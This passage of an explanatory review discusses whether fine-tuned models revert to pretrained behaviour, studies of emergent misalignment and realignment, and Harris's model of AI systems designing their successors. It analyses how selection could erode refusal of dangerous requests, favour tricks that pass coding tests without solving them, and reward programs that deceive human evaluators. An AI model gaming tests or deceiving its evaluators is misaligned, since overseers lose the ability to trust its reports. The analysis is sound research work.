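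But the models that started highest also ended lowest. A spring that pulls every model back to the same place would explain why they fell faster, but not why they finished below the others. Training on negative reviews also pushes a model towards negative reviews, whether or not pretraining pulls it back. To separate these two effects, we could add random noise to the weights or train the model on unrelated text, and see whether its behaviour moves towards that of the pretrained model.

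In another test, they saved three versions of a model during alignment training and had each one generate text. Training a later version on an earlier version's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. They conclude that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so the result might only mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

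*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this theory and attributes reversion especially to training examples with large gradients. These examples also tend to change the weights more, which could damage many traits even without any special pull towards pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the average correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.30, so one model's scores accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in the other's. Even that correlation might arise because some questions tend to get harmful answers from any model. Emergent misalignment is therefore probably not just a return to pretrained behaviour.

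If small datasets leave fragile traits, a harmful trait from narrow fine-tuning should be easy to remove too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed enough to remove such a trait, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly, and neither state appeared to be permanent. A superficial feature of the data can therefore be mistaken for a difference in stability.

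### When survival of the flattest would apply literally

Survival of the flattest would apply literally if someone kept many copies of a model, repeatedly altered their weights at random, and made more copies of the best performers. The new copies would have to inherit the alterations, and the alterations would have to be frequent and damaging enough to offset differences in performance. The trained weights of the self-replicating networks described earlier don't meet these conditions, because each network inherited a design and then learned its weights from scratch.

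Even in such a population, selection would preserve only the traits that affected performance on the test. Suppose the test measures only coding, and each round of noise destroys the ability to refuse dangerous requests in 5 percent of the copies that still have it. After 20 rounds, about 36 percent of the copies would still refuse. The ability would last longer if the same damage usually also hurt coding, because selection would then remove many of the damaged copies. A trick for passing the coding test without solving the problems would also score well, so selection would favour versions that survived noise.

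#### Systems that design their successors

Harris doubts that the theory applies to AI systems that design their own successors. His version of survival of the flattest assumes random, symmetric mutation, whereas an AI system would choose its changes, and its successor might have little in common with it. He therefore models possible designs as an endless branching tree in which no design recurs. A population on this tree need not settle into a steady state, so there may be no stable quasispecies whose growth rate Λ we could calculate.

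One-way change alone doesn't rule out an advantage for robustness. In the simple model of a single fitness peak, mutants never return to the original type, yet the share of a type's offspring that still work helps decide which type wins. Harris's model has a similar quantity, the lineage exponent, which is the long-run average growth factor of a program's descendants. A program that designs good successors can beat one that performs better itself but designs bad ones. But this advantage would come from skill at design and needn't be related to flat regions of weight space.

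Exact copying could remove even that advantage. Suppose one program has a fitness of 1.5 but designs only useless successors, while another has a fitness of 1.4 and designs successors as good as itself. Without exact copying, the first program's line soon dies out. But if 1 percent of its successors are "locked" copies, which always reproduce themselves exactly, those copies multiply by 1.5 each generation and overtake the second line after about 67 generations. Harris proves that if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value the population can reach. Being on a tall, narrow peak is then no disadvantage, because locked copies never mutate off it.

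High fitness is good for people only if the test rewards what they want. In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and its success at deceiving human evaluators, and the two evolve independently. With locked copies and a limit on fitness, both rise to their highest reachable values. Harris suggests that automated tests could reduce selection for deceiving people, though programs might still find ways to exploit the tests. He also acknowledges that his model omits communication between AI systems and the reuse or merging of earlier code. If developers can return to old designs and combine them, the process would be less one-way than his tree assumes.
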